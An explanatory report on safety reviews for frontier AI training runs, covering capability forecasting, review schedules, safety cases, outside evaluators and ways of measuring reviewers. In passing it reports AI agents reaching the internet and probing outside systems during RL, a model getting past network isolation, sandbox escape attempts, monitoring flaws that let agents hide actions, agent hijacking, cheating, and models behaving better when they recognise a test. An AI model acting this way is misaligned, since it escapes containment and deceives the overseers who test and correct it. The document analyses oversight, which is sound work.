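A developer could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know which dangerous abilities the model will have, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. If one token in 10,000 comes from code for breaking into computers, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the model has become much better at writing such code. But that improvement lowers its average loss by only 0.0004, which nobody would notice within a fall from 2.00 to 1.90.

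Researchers have tried to predict scores on particular tests. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) recounts how OpenAI did this for GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation. The average improved smoothly, but larger models did worse than smaller ones on some individual problems.

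Later work was less encouraging. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores rose predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, got worse or showed no trend. Measuring loss on programming code instead of web pages could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed better. The researchers acknowledge that better methods may overcome some of these difficulties.

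Other research has found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same abilities, even if their designs differ. The two findings are compatible. If two models both have a loss of 2.00, you can learn a lot about one by testing the other, but you may learn little about a model with a loss of 1.90. A frontier run is usually meant to reach a lower loss than any of the developer's earlier models, so a reviewer may learn little about the new model by testing the earlier ones.

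Forecasts are most accurate when they predict scores on familiar tests for runs modestly larger than those already completed. Krajewski's team at Apple ran 130 experiments and predicted scores directly from computation, without using loss as an intermediate step. They fitted their equation to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 tests the average error was about 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. But their largest runs used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/2,500 of California's threshold. They also left out small models that scored within five points of random guessing, because those results were too noisy. The method therefore can't forecast an ability that no small model shows, so OpenAI could not have used it on the 198 ExploitGym tasks that none of its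 models had solved.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested a way to forecast a model's later abilities by measuring how well it predicts each step of an expert's written solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem on its own may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step, which is a sign that the ability is developing. The researchers used early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to forecast its scores on ten tests after about 18 times as much training. Their average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on ordinary loss.

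A safety team could try the same thing with expert accounts of a cyberattack, though no one has yet tested whether it works. Patel's team did not test the method on agents that use tools, and its 18-fold forecast was for multiple-choice questions. The forecast also needed checkpoints from the run being forecast, so a developer could use it to decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one. For choices made before training, the team used models with 4 million to 90 million parameters to rank 25 training datasets for a billion-parameter model, and ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly.

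Forecasts that are off by two to six points are accurate enough to be useful if the developer reports the errors honestly. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and forecasts that its next model will complete 15%. If its past forecasts have often been wrong by six points, it should prepare as though the model will reach 20%.

### Sudden gains

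Dangerous tasks often have many steps, so gradual improvement at each step can produce a sudden improvement on the whole task. If a break-in takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole attack in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 60%. Researchers sometimes call such a jump an artifact of scoring, since the model's skill at each step rose smoothly. The increase in successful attacks is still real, but a forecaster can predict it by measuring the steps separately.

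Some jumps in ability are harder to explain away. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, gave OpenAI feedback on its first safety framework. It cited research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation. SaferAI thought a model's risks could change over a threefold increase or less. It wanted developers to work on "risk scaling laws" that would predict when a model will become dangerous, so they could add protections at the start of the final run.

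No such law exists for a model's conduct, and one would be hard to write. OpenAI's model attacked outside systems far less often when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software, so a forecast of conduct would have to specify the model, the tasks, the tools and the surrounding software.

### What RL training does to a forecast

A forecast made before pretraining has to cover the RL training that follows. The added difficulty depends on whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

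There is good evidence that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning (RL) comes from making models more reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments by Yue and colleagues in which models trained with RL did better than the original models when given a few attempts at each problem, but the original models often caught up when given many. A model that succeeds on average once in 50 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. RL can make it succeed consistently. A tester who gave the model only one attempt before RL would usually conclude that it couldn't do the task.

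Before an RL run, evaluators could give the model hundreds of attempts at each dangerous task and treat any success as a sign of what it may soon do routinely. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports this test, since models that did better with repeated attempts before RL generally did better afterwards too. But in the same experiments, RL applied directly to pretraining checkpoints also raised the rate of success within 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model's existing successes more frequent. Failing every attempt before the run therefore doesn't prove that the model will be safe after it.

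Pretraining loss also helps somewhat. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower loss almost always started RL with higher scores, and a curve based on loss alone accounted for about 70% of the variation. The paper tested its wider forecasts on models with 32 million and 410 million parameters, which are tiny compared with frontier models.

A model's scores just before RL can be a misleading guide to its scores afterwards. Before RL, developers often train a model to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), repeating this training on the same data can raise a model's score but leave it less room to improve during RL, so it sometimes ends up worse than it would have without the repetition. In one model family, Qwen3, scores before RL seemed unrelated to scores afterwards.

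A trial run may be a better guide. Across two starting models and 18 RL runs, *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that runs from the same model tended to improve on the same problems, while runs from the other model improved on different ones. Existing checkpoints predicted the gains better than anything the researchers could calculate beforehand. A developer could therefore do a short RL run in a well-isolated environment, test the result, and use it to forecast the full run. This requires a pretrained model, which is a good reason to hold a separate review between pretraining and RL.

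### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed basing the industry's shared limits on perplexity and other measurements. He argues that most new abilities come from pretraining, and that later methods mainly draw them out. If he is right, developers could use a measure of pretraining to tell that new abilities are coming, even when nobody knows what they will be. OpenAI also published its own log-perplexity (the same thing as loss), measured on company code that it keeps out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary writing, so these figures are much lower than those in the example above. The table converts them to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

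| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Pachocki doesn't know |

The last row shows how a reviewer could use the measure. If a developer predicts from its scaling law that its next run will end at 0.69, the run is entering a range where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities", and he warns that OpenAI may not yet have tests for them. That is a reason to prepare stronger containment and more varied tests, but the predicted value doesn't show whether the danger will be in biology or hacking. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would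 appear at the earlier levels either, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted them.

Pachocki also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable at that level, partly because models will more often recognize that they are being tested. So by the time the measure gives a warning, the tests that should follow may be harder to trust.

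Perplexity does not capture gains from reasoning, as Pachocki admits, and this has mattered a great deal at OpenAI. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they are almost three years apart and OpenAI's models learned to reason at length in that time. A limit on perplexity alone would not have triggered a review for any of that progress. Pretraining has since sped up again, beginning with GPT-5.3, so the measure would be more informative now than it was in 2024. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the leap in mathematics but doubts that it proves lower perplexity was the cause, since many things were improving at once.

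Losses are difficult to compare across companies because companies use different data and different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose company A's model has a loss of 2.00 per token and its tokens average four bytes of text, while company B's has a loss of 2.30 and its tokens average five bytes. Dividing each loss by 0.693 converts it to bits, and dividing again by the number of bytes per token gives 0.72 bits per byte for A and 0.66 for B. B's model is therefore the better predictor, despite its higher loss per token.

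Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested using bits per byte for this reason. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the comparison is direct. Companies can therefore compare models if they share a test set, though Suleyman described Microsoft's access as a special case.

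Differences in training data would still affect loss measured in bits per byte. Patel's team used loss on ordinary web text to rank 18 reasoning models from six families, and the ranking agreed only weakly with the models' scores on hard tests (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). A developer could also exploit this. If the industry's limit were based on how well a model predicts code, the developer could stay within it by leaving some code out of pretraining and adding it later.

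Pachocki also admits that perplexity doesn't directly measure any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go. This unknown floor, the L∞ of the scaling law, makes it hard to set a limit. A model that goes from 0.70 to 0.65 has removed half of its remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only an eighth if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger gains between them.

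The proposed safety milestone is vaguer than the perplexity measure. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the proposal leaves open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and urged other companies to publish their scores. For now, perplexity may be most useful within one company, where the test set and tokenizer can stay the same. A reviewer could compare the loss a developer predicted for its last run with the actual loss, then decide how far to trust its prediction for the next run.

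### Once, at checkpoints, or as computation grows

A regulator could require one review before the run, reviews at checkpoints chosen in advance, or a review each time computation has grown by a fixed factor. For example, a 100-day pretraining run that uses ten times as much computation as the previous model's, at a steady rate, would match the old total on day 10. Reviews at each later doubling, the interval OpenAI once promised, would come on days 20, 40 and 80. Reviews at each fourfold increase would come only on day 40. If reviews were scheduled every ten days, computation would double between day 10 and day 20 but grow by just 11% between day 90 and day 100.

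SaferAI preferred testing at every doubling of computation to Anthropic's old interval of every fourfold increase. If an ability emerges over a fivefold increase, a doubling schedule will always place at least two tests within that range, while a fourfold schedule may place only one. If the ability emerges over a threefold increase, it could appear entirely between two tests on the fourfold schedule.

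Neither interval works well for RL. If RL adds 50% to the computation used for a finished base model, the total doesn't double, so no review is due. Yet OpenAI's model probed outside systems more and more often as its RL training went on. Reviews at set points in the RL run might have caught that change, and so might an alert based on the model's behavior.

SaferAI also described a problem with checkpoint reviews, which is that a developer whose model fails a test can go back to the last checkpoint, change the training a little and try again until the model passes. Retrying favors models that score just under every limit, or that happen to do worse in tests than in real use. Reviewers should therefore see every failed attempt and keep some of their tests secret.

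| Schedule | What it is good for | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One review before the run | Security, isolation, faulty tasks and stopping rules, while they are still cheap to change | Unexpected abilities, and bad habits the model picks up in training |
| Reviews at chosen checkpoints | Real evidence about a real model, including its conduct in RL | Faults that do damage before the first checkpoint; abilities that appear between checkpoints |
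| Reviews at fixed increases in computation | Growing abilities in pretraining, with the same rule for every company | Gains from RL or better software that use little extra computation |

Reviewers also have to decide whether to pause the run during testing. If tests on the day-40 checkpoint take ten days and training continues, the model will have had 25% more computation by the time the results arrive. That is usually tolerable in pretraining, as long as the weights are secure. An RL agent can act in the meantime, so the developer has more reason to pause RL training until the results arrive.

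The forecast made before the run can also improve the later reviews. If the developer has written down the loss and test scores it expects on days 20, 40 and 80, a reviewer can see at once when the model is ahead of the forecast. A model that scores far better than predicted on a hacking test should get an unscheduled review, even if it is still below the danger threshold, because the developer's other predictions may be wrong too.

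## How to judge whether a review was sound

A developer can schedule a safety review at the right time and still learn nothing from it. The reviewers may see only what the training team chose to show them, or finish their report after training has begun. Eight questions help distinguish a sound review from a formality, and outsiders can often answer several of them without seeing confidential information.

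| Question | Sound answer | Weak answer that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Did the review finish before the run? | Reviewers signed off before training started or resumed | The developer filed the review on the day training began |
| Did the developer fix the pass criteria beforehand? | A dated document lists the results that would stop the run | Managers looked at the results and found them acceptable |
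| Did it cover the training environment as well as the model? | Reviewers attacked the sandboxes, shared servers and monitoring | Reviewers looked at the previous model's test scores |
| Did the reviewers have enough access? | They could open code, logs and checkpoints, and talk to staff in private | They read a report that the developer had written |
| Were they independent of the training team? | Their pay and careers did not depend on the run | They came from another team under the same research head |
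| Could they stop the run? | A named reviewer could, and the developer had to obey | They advised an executive who wanted the run |
| Did the developer publish the reasoning? | It published the argument and marked what it had removed | It announced that the run met a high standard |
| Did anyone later compare the predictions with events? | The developer published each prediction beside the outcome | Nobody opened the review again |

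It is easy to overlook whether the developer set its criteria before testing. Suppose an existing model attacks a sandbox 1,000 times and escapes three times. If the developer had written down that a single escape would postpone the run, it now has to fix the sandbox and test again. Without a written criterion, somebody will point out that 99.7% of the attacks failed, and the run will probably go ahead.

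A reader shouldn't add the answers up to a score out of eight, because reviewers with excellent access may achieve nothing if the executive who receives their report can ignore it. Publishing the report partly makes up for the lack of a veto, because a company that ignores a public warning will have to explain why if something goes wrong.

### How a safety case is built

OpenAI now asks for a safety case before a frontier RL run, so anyone judging its reviews needs to know what a good safety case contains. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and makers of cars, medical systems and tall buildings have since taken them up. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues wanted AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training, as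 well as to deploy.

A safety case has a claim, evidence, an argument that connects the two, and a list of conditions under which the claim holds. The table shows an invented safety case for one claim about a training run.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | No agent in this 30-day RL run will reach the public internet |
| Conditions | Nobody changes the cluster's network settings; no checkpoint completes more than 30% of a set of escape tasks; nobody finds a new flaw in the virtual machines |
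| Argument | An agent would have to escape its sandbox, then its virtual machine, then the cluster, and the cluster has no open connection to the outside |
| Evidence | A list of every network connection, with proof that each is closed; 300 escape attempts by existing models, all unsuccessful |

The 300 failed escape attempts rule out, at 95% confidence, only escape rates above about 1% per attempt. If the agents work through 100,000 tasks during the run, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 escapes. The new model may also be better at escaping than the models that tried. The attempts are worth making because they can expose a fault, but they fall far short of proving the claim.

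So the case depends on the list of connections. Somebody from outside the training team should check the list against the hardware and look for connections that engineers kept open for a good reason, such as logging. The training team could also make a more modest claim, that staff will stop the run within an hour if an agent gets out. A rehearsal can test that claim directly.

The conditions limit how long the approval lasts. If a checkpoint completes 35% of the escape tasks on day 12, the team no longer has a valid case and should pause the run until it has written a new one. Without conditions, the review would still look valid on day 30 despite that result.

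### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from older industries and left out much of what makes it work. They object most to the timing. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about finished models, arguing that a model is safe because testers couldn't get it to do anything terrible. Passengers can trust an aircraft engine because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing what happens when birds fly into it is only one step in that process.

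Feakins and colleagues also find claims with no argument connecting them to the evidence. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why those results are enough. The invented case above would have had the same fault if it had gone straight from 300 failed attempts to the conclusion that the run was safe.

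The York researchers wrote before OpenAI published its September guidelines, which address part of their criticism by moving the safety case into training. But the guidelines cover only RL training, and the researchers also object to dividing a system's life into separate safety cases. A developer that writes its first case after pretraining has already decided whether to leave dangerous biology out of the training data, without having to defend that decision.

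AI developers can reply that their evidence is much less mature. An aircraft engineer can draw on decades of measurements of how metal cracks, while nobody can say with similar confidence what an RL run will teach a model. Feakins and colleagues concede a good deal of this. They expect that many of the older industries' numerical methods will struggle with AI, and they note that AI has no established standards from which a developer could derive its safety requirements. (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, Mowshowitz reports.)

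The reply is a good reason not to require precise failure rates, but developers should still keep records. A developer doesn't need to understand how the model works to log each hazard, write down what it did about it, and name the person who accepted the remaining risk. If a log had listed the package server as an unresolved hazard, OpenAI might have delayed the 7 July restart of its cybersecurity tests.

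Safety cases have failed in older industries too. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, thinks writing safety cases harms people's judgment and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A dissenting report is a sensible precaution against both problems, provided its author doesn't suffer for writing it.

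Feakins and colleagues think a safe organization matters more as a system becomes more capable. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, would probably agree. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks the company moves from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care, and that AI laboratories need backup systems like those of a nuclear plant or a busy airport. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. A safety case can include evidence about how safely the organization works, such as how many weeks the reviewers had and how often staff reported problems.

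### When a model recognizes a test

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from observing a model's behavior, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for random guessing.

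A test's result can change if the model detects that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for deception, trained models to reason, before acting, about written rules against deceiving people. The rate of covert misconduct fell from over 10% to under 1%, which Feakins and colleagues cite as an example of risk reduction. But the experimenters also found that models misbehaved less when they classified the situation as a test, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use.

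Cheating causes a similar problem for tests of ability. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

Reviewers can give more weight to evidence that a model can't easily improve by behaving better when tested. They can check network connections and read the scoring code. They can also study records of what earlier models did in training and internal use, where there were fewer signs of a test. These records are imperfect because a model may always act as if it is being tested, but OpenAI's worst problems in 2026 appeared in such records.

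### Who checks from outside

Anthropic has given an outside evaluator the most access. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

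METR takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's funding comes from donations by individuals and foundations and from public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Still, Anthropic chose METR and could presumably decline to invite it back.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it for money or operations. But one evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting company Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports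 that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Faculty therefore doesn't look financially independent of Anthropic.

OpenAI's four assessors have narrower jobs, according to the terms Mowshowitz gives. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest RL run to date and may set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. Transluce has six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers look inside models during training, and its findings are mainly for them. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

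Employees help an outsider find blind spots, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Von Arx says only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

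Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This is useful, but it won't help much if employees are afraid to talk. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during outside safety work. Mowshowitz fears that the firings will discourage others, whether or not they were justified.

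The Hugging Face investigation shows how much time matters. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days at OpenAI, and eventually six, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI. To read the agents' 70,000 messages and files on site, each reviewer would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt, who took part, said the AI-generated analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The main findings fit OpenAI's own account, but everyone could easily have missed a small event among those messages.

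A smaller review shows that outside evaluators can find flaws when they have access. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around their security limits. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

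METR has often had to accept conditions of this sort. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies supplied their most capable internal models and then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged whether Anthropic had given enough information to support its main claims, and tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. Readers have to trust METR's account of that evidence, which often depends on METR trusting what the company tells it.

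The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may add auditors. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies had signed it, and that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI counts its four assessors towards its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Illinois's audit law could be stronger than a voluntary promise, but a developer that chooses and pays its auditor would have much the same influence over that auditor as a company has over its accountants. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who will audit the companies' risk reports and who will decide whether they are good enough. He still values the reports because they often contain things that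 embarrass the companies.

Government institutes have public money and, in some areas, access to secret intelligence. Their work with developers depends on voluntary agreements, and they can't block a run, but they still find flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time.

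The Future of Life Institute grades companies from outside, using public documents and a survey. In its late 2025 index, it found that none of eight companies had a public safety plan with numerical limits on the risk of losing control of AI. The institute relies on donations and it campaigns against superintelligence, so companies may question its grades, but anyone can check that finding. An index also goes out of date quickly. This one includes a commitment to pause training that Anthropic dropped in February.

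| Checker | Access | Power | Funding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Publish without approval | Donors and public bodies | Can't see model architecture |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, data and staff | Publish within agreed limits | METR as above; no payment terms found for the others | Short, narrow projects |
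| METR on Hugging Face | Six days on site | Publish findings | As above | Too much material for three people |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | Not settled | None in law | Not settled | Companies can withdraw |
| CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute | Early access by agreement | Advise the developer | Taxpayers | Depend on cooperation |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Public documents and a survey | Publicity | Donations | Can't see inside a company |

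None of these bodies can stop a training run. Courts have stronger powers. They can, for example, order a company to hand over documents. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI may dispute that description, but if the case proceeds, it could reveal records that no evaluator has been able to publish.

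### Measuring the reviewers

A company can test how well its reviewers find faults by planting some. Someone outside the training and review teams adds, say, ten faults to a copy of the plan and its systems. One might be a network connection missing from the official list, another a task that no model can complete, and a third a monitor that fails to record some actions. If the reviewers find seven, their detection rate is 70%.

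Ten faults are too few to estimate the reviewers' detection rate precisely. If they found seven, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If they found 28 of 40, the estimate would still be 70%, but the range would narrow to 53–83%.

The result also helps estimate how many real faults the reviewers missed. If they find 70% of the planted faults and 14 real ones, there were probably about 20 real ones (14 ÷ 0.7), so about six remain undetected. The true number may be higher, because somebody had to think of each planted fault, and the worst real faults are often ones nobody thought of.

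Two teams can make a similar estimate without planting any faults. Suppose one team finds 12 real faults, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably finds about half of all faults. Since it found 10, the total is about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. This works only if the teams search independently. If both use the same AI model to look for problems, they will tend to find and miss the same things, and the estimate will be too low.

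A review team's predictions are another source of evidence. Suppose a team must state the chance of a serious failure before each of five runs, and the fifth run fails. A team that said 20% every time was right on average but gave no help in choosing which run to hold. A team that said 5% for each of the first four and 60% for the fifth was much more useful. The Brier score measures this difference by averaging the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, with a failure counted as 1 and no failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and the first team scores 0.16 and the second 0.034.

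Counting how many runs the reviewers changed or stopped also helps. If reviewers have approved 30 plans without altering any, either the plans were excellent or the reviewers aren't doing much. OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced several holds, but neither has published the number of runs it reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. The count can also mislead. It may be low because training teams expected a tough review and fixed their plans beforehand, or high because teams that wanted to look well supervised left in obvious flaws for the reviewers to remove.

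A good safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a developer completes 20 independent runs without a serious failure. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with this at 95% confidence, look for the rate p at which 20 clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The developer could therefore still have a failure rate of up to about 14% of runs. It would need 299 clean runs to bring that limit below 1%, and no company trains nearly that many frontier models.

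Even 14% may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the runs are independent and that somebody notices every failure. A developer's runs share servers, software and staff, so one hidden weakness can threaten all of them. Failures can also go unnoticed. OpenAI's leaders didn't know in May that agents had reached the internet from training, and would probably have counted those runs as clean. A company can get evidence faster by planting faults for reviewers to find. It can plant 40 in a month, and nobody gets hurt if the reviewers miss one.

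### OpenAI's August hold and Anthropic's delay

The table applies the eight questions to the largest RL run that OpenAI held until 28 August and to the pretraining run that Anthropic has moved to January.

| Question | OpenAI's August hold | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Finished before the run? | Yes, on OpenAI's account | Review continues; the run has not started |
| Criteria fixed beforehand? | Not public; OpenAI named kinds of evidence but no pass mark | Not public; Anthropic speaks of a "higher standard" |
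| Environment as well as model? | Yes; OpenAI attacked and repaired its research systems and trained smaller models to study their behavior | Partly; the work covers security, RL environments and training data, but no model exists yet |
| Enough access? | Partly; two outsiders tested the monitoring, but not the case for this run | Not public; METR has broad access, but may not be reviewing this decision |
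| Independent of the training team? | Not public | Not public |
| Could they stop the run? | OpenAI's leaders could; no outsider could | Anthropic's leaders can; no outsider can |
| Reasoning published? | Partly; a post gave reasons but no safety case | Partly; an essay and a prospectus gave reasons but no safety case |
| Predictions compared with events? | Not public | Too early |

OpenAI does somewhat better on the evidence it has described. But 23 days after OpenAI lifted the hold, a model in training got past its network isolation. OpenAI hasn't said whether that happened in the run it had held. If it did, the review's judgment about containment was wrong. METR's study of OpenAI's largest RL run to date may settle the matter, if that is the run OpenAI held.

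Anthropic acted at an earlier stage, but outsiders can't confirm much of what it did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It accepts that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's employees may be able to see the schedule, and one sentence from them confirming the dates would answer most of this complaint.

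Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic still has time to write down its criteria for "good enough" and give them to METR before the results come in. It would have to keep some of the security details secret, but it could publish the rest, along with the date it set the criteria.
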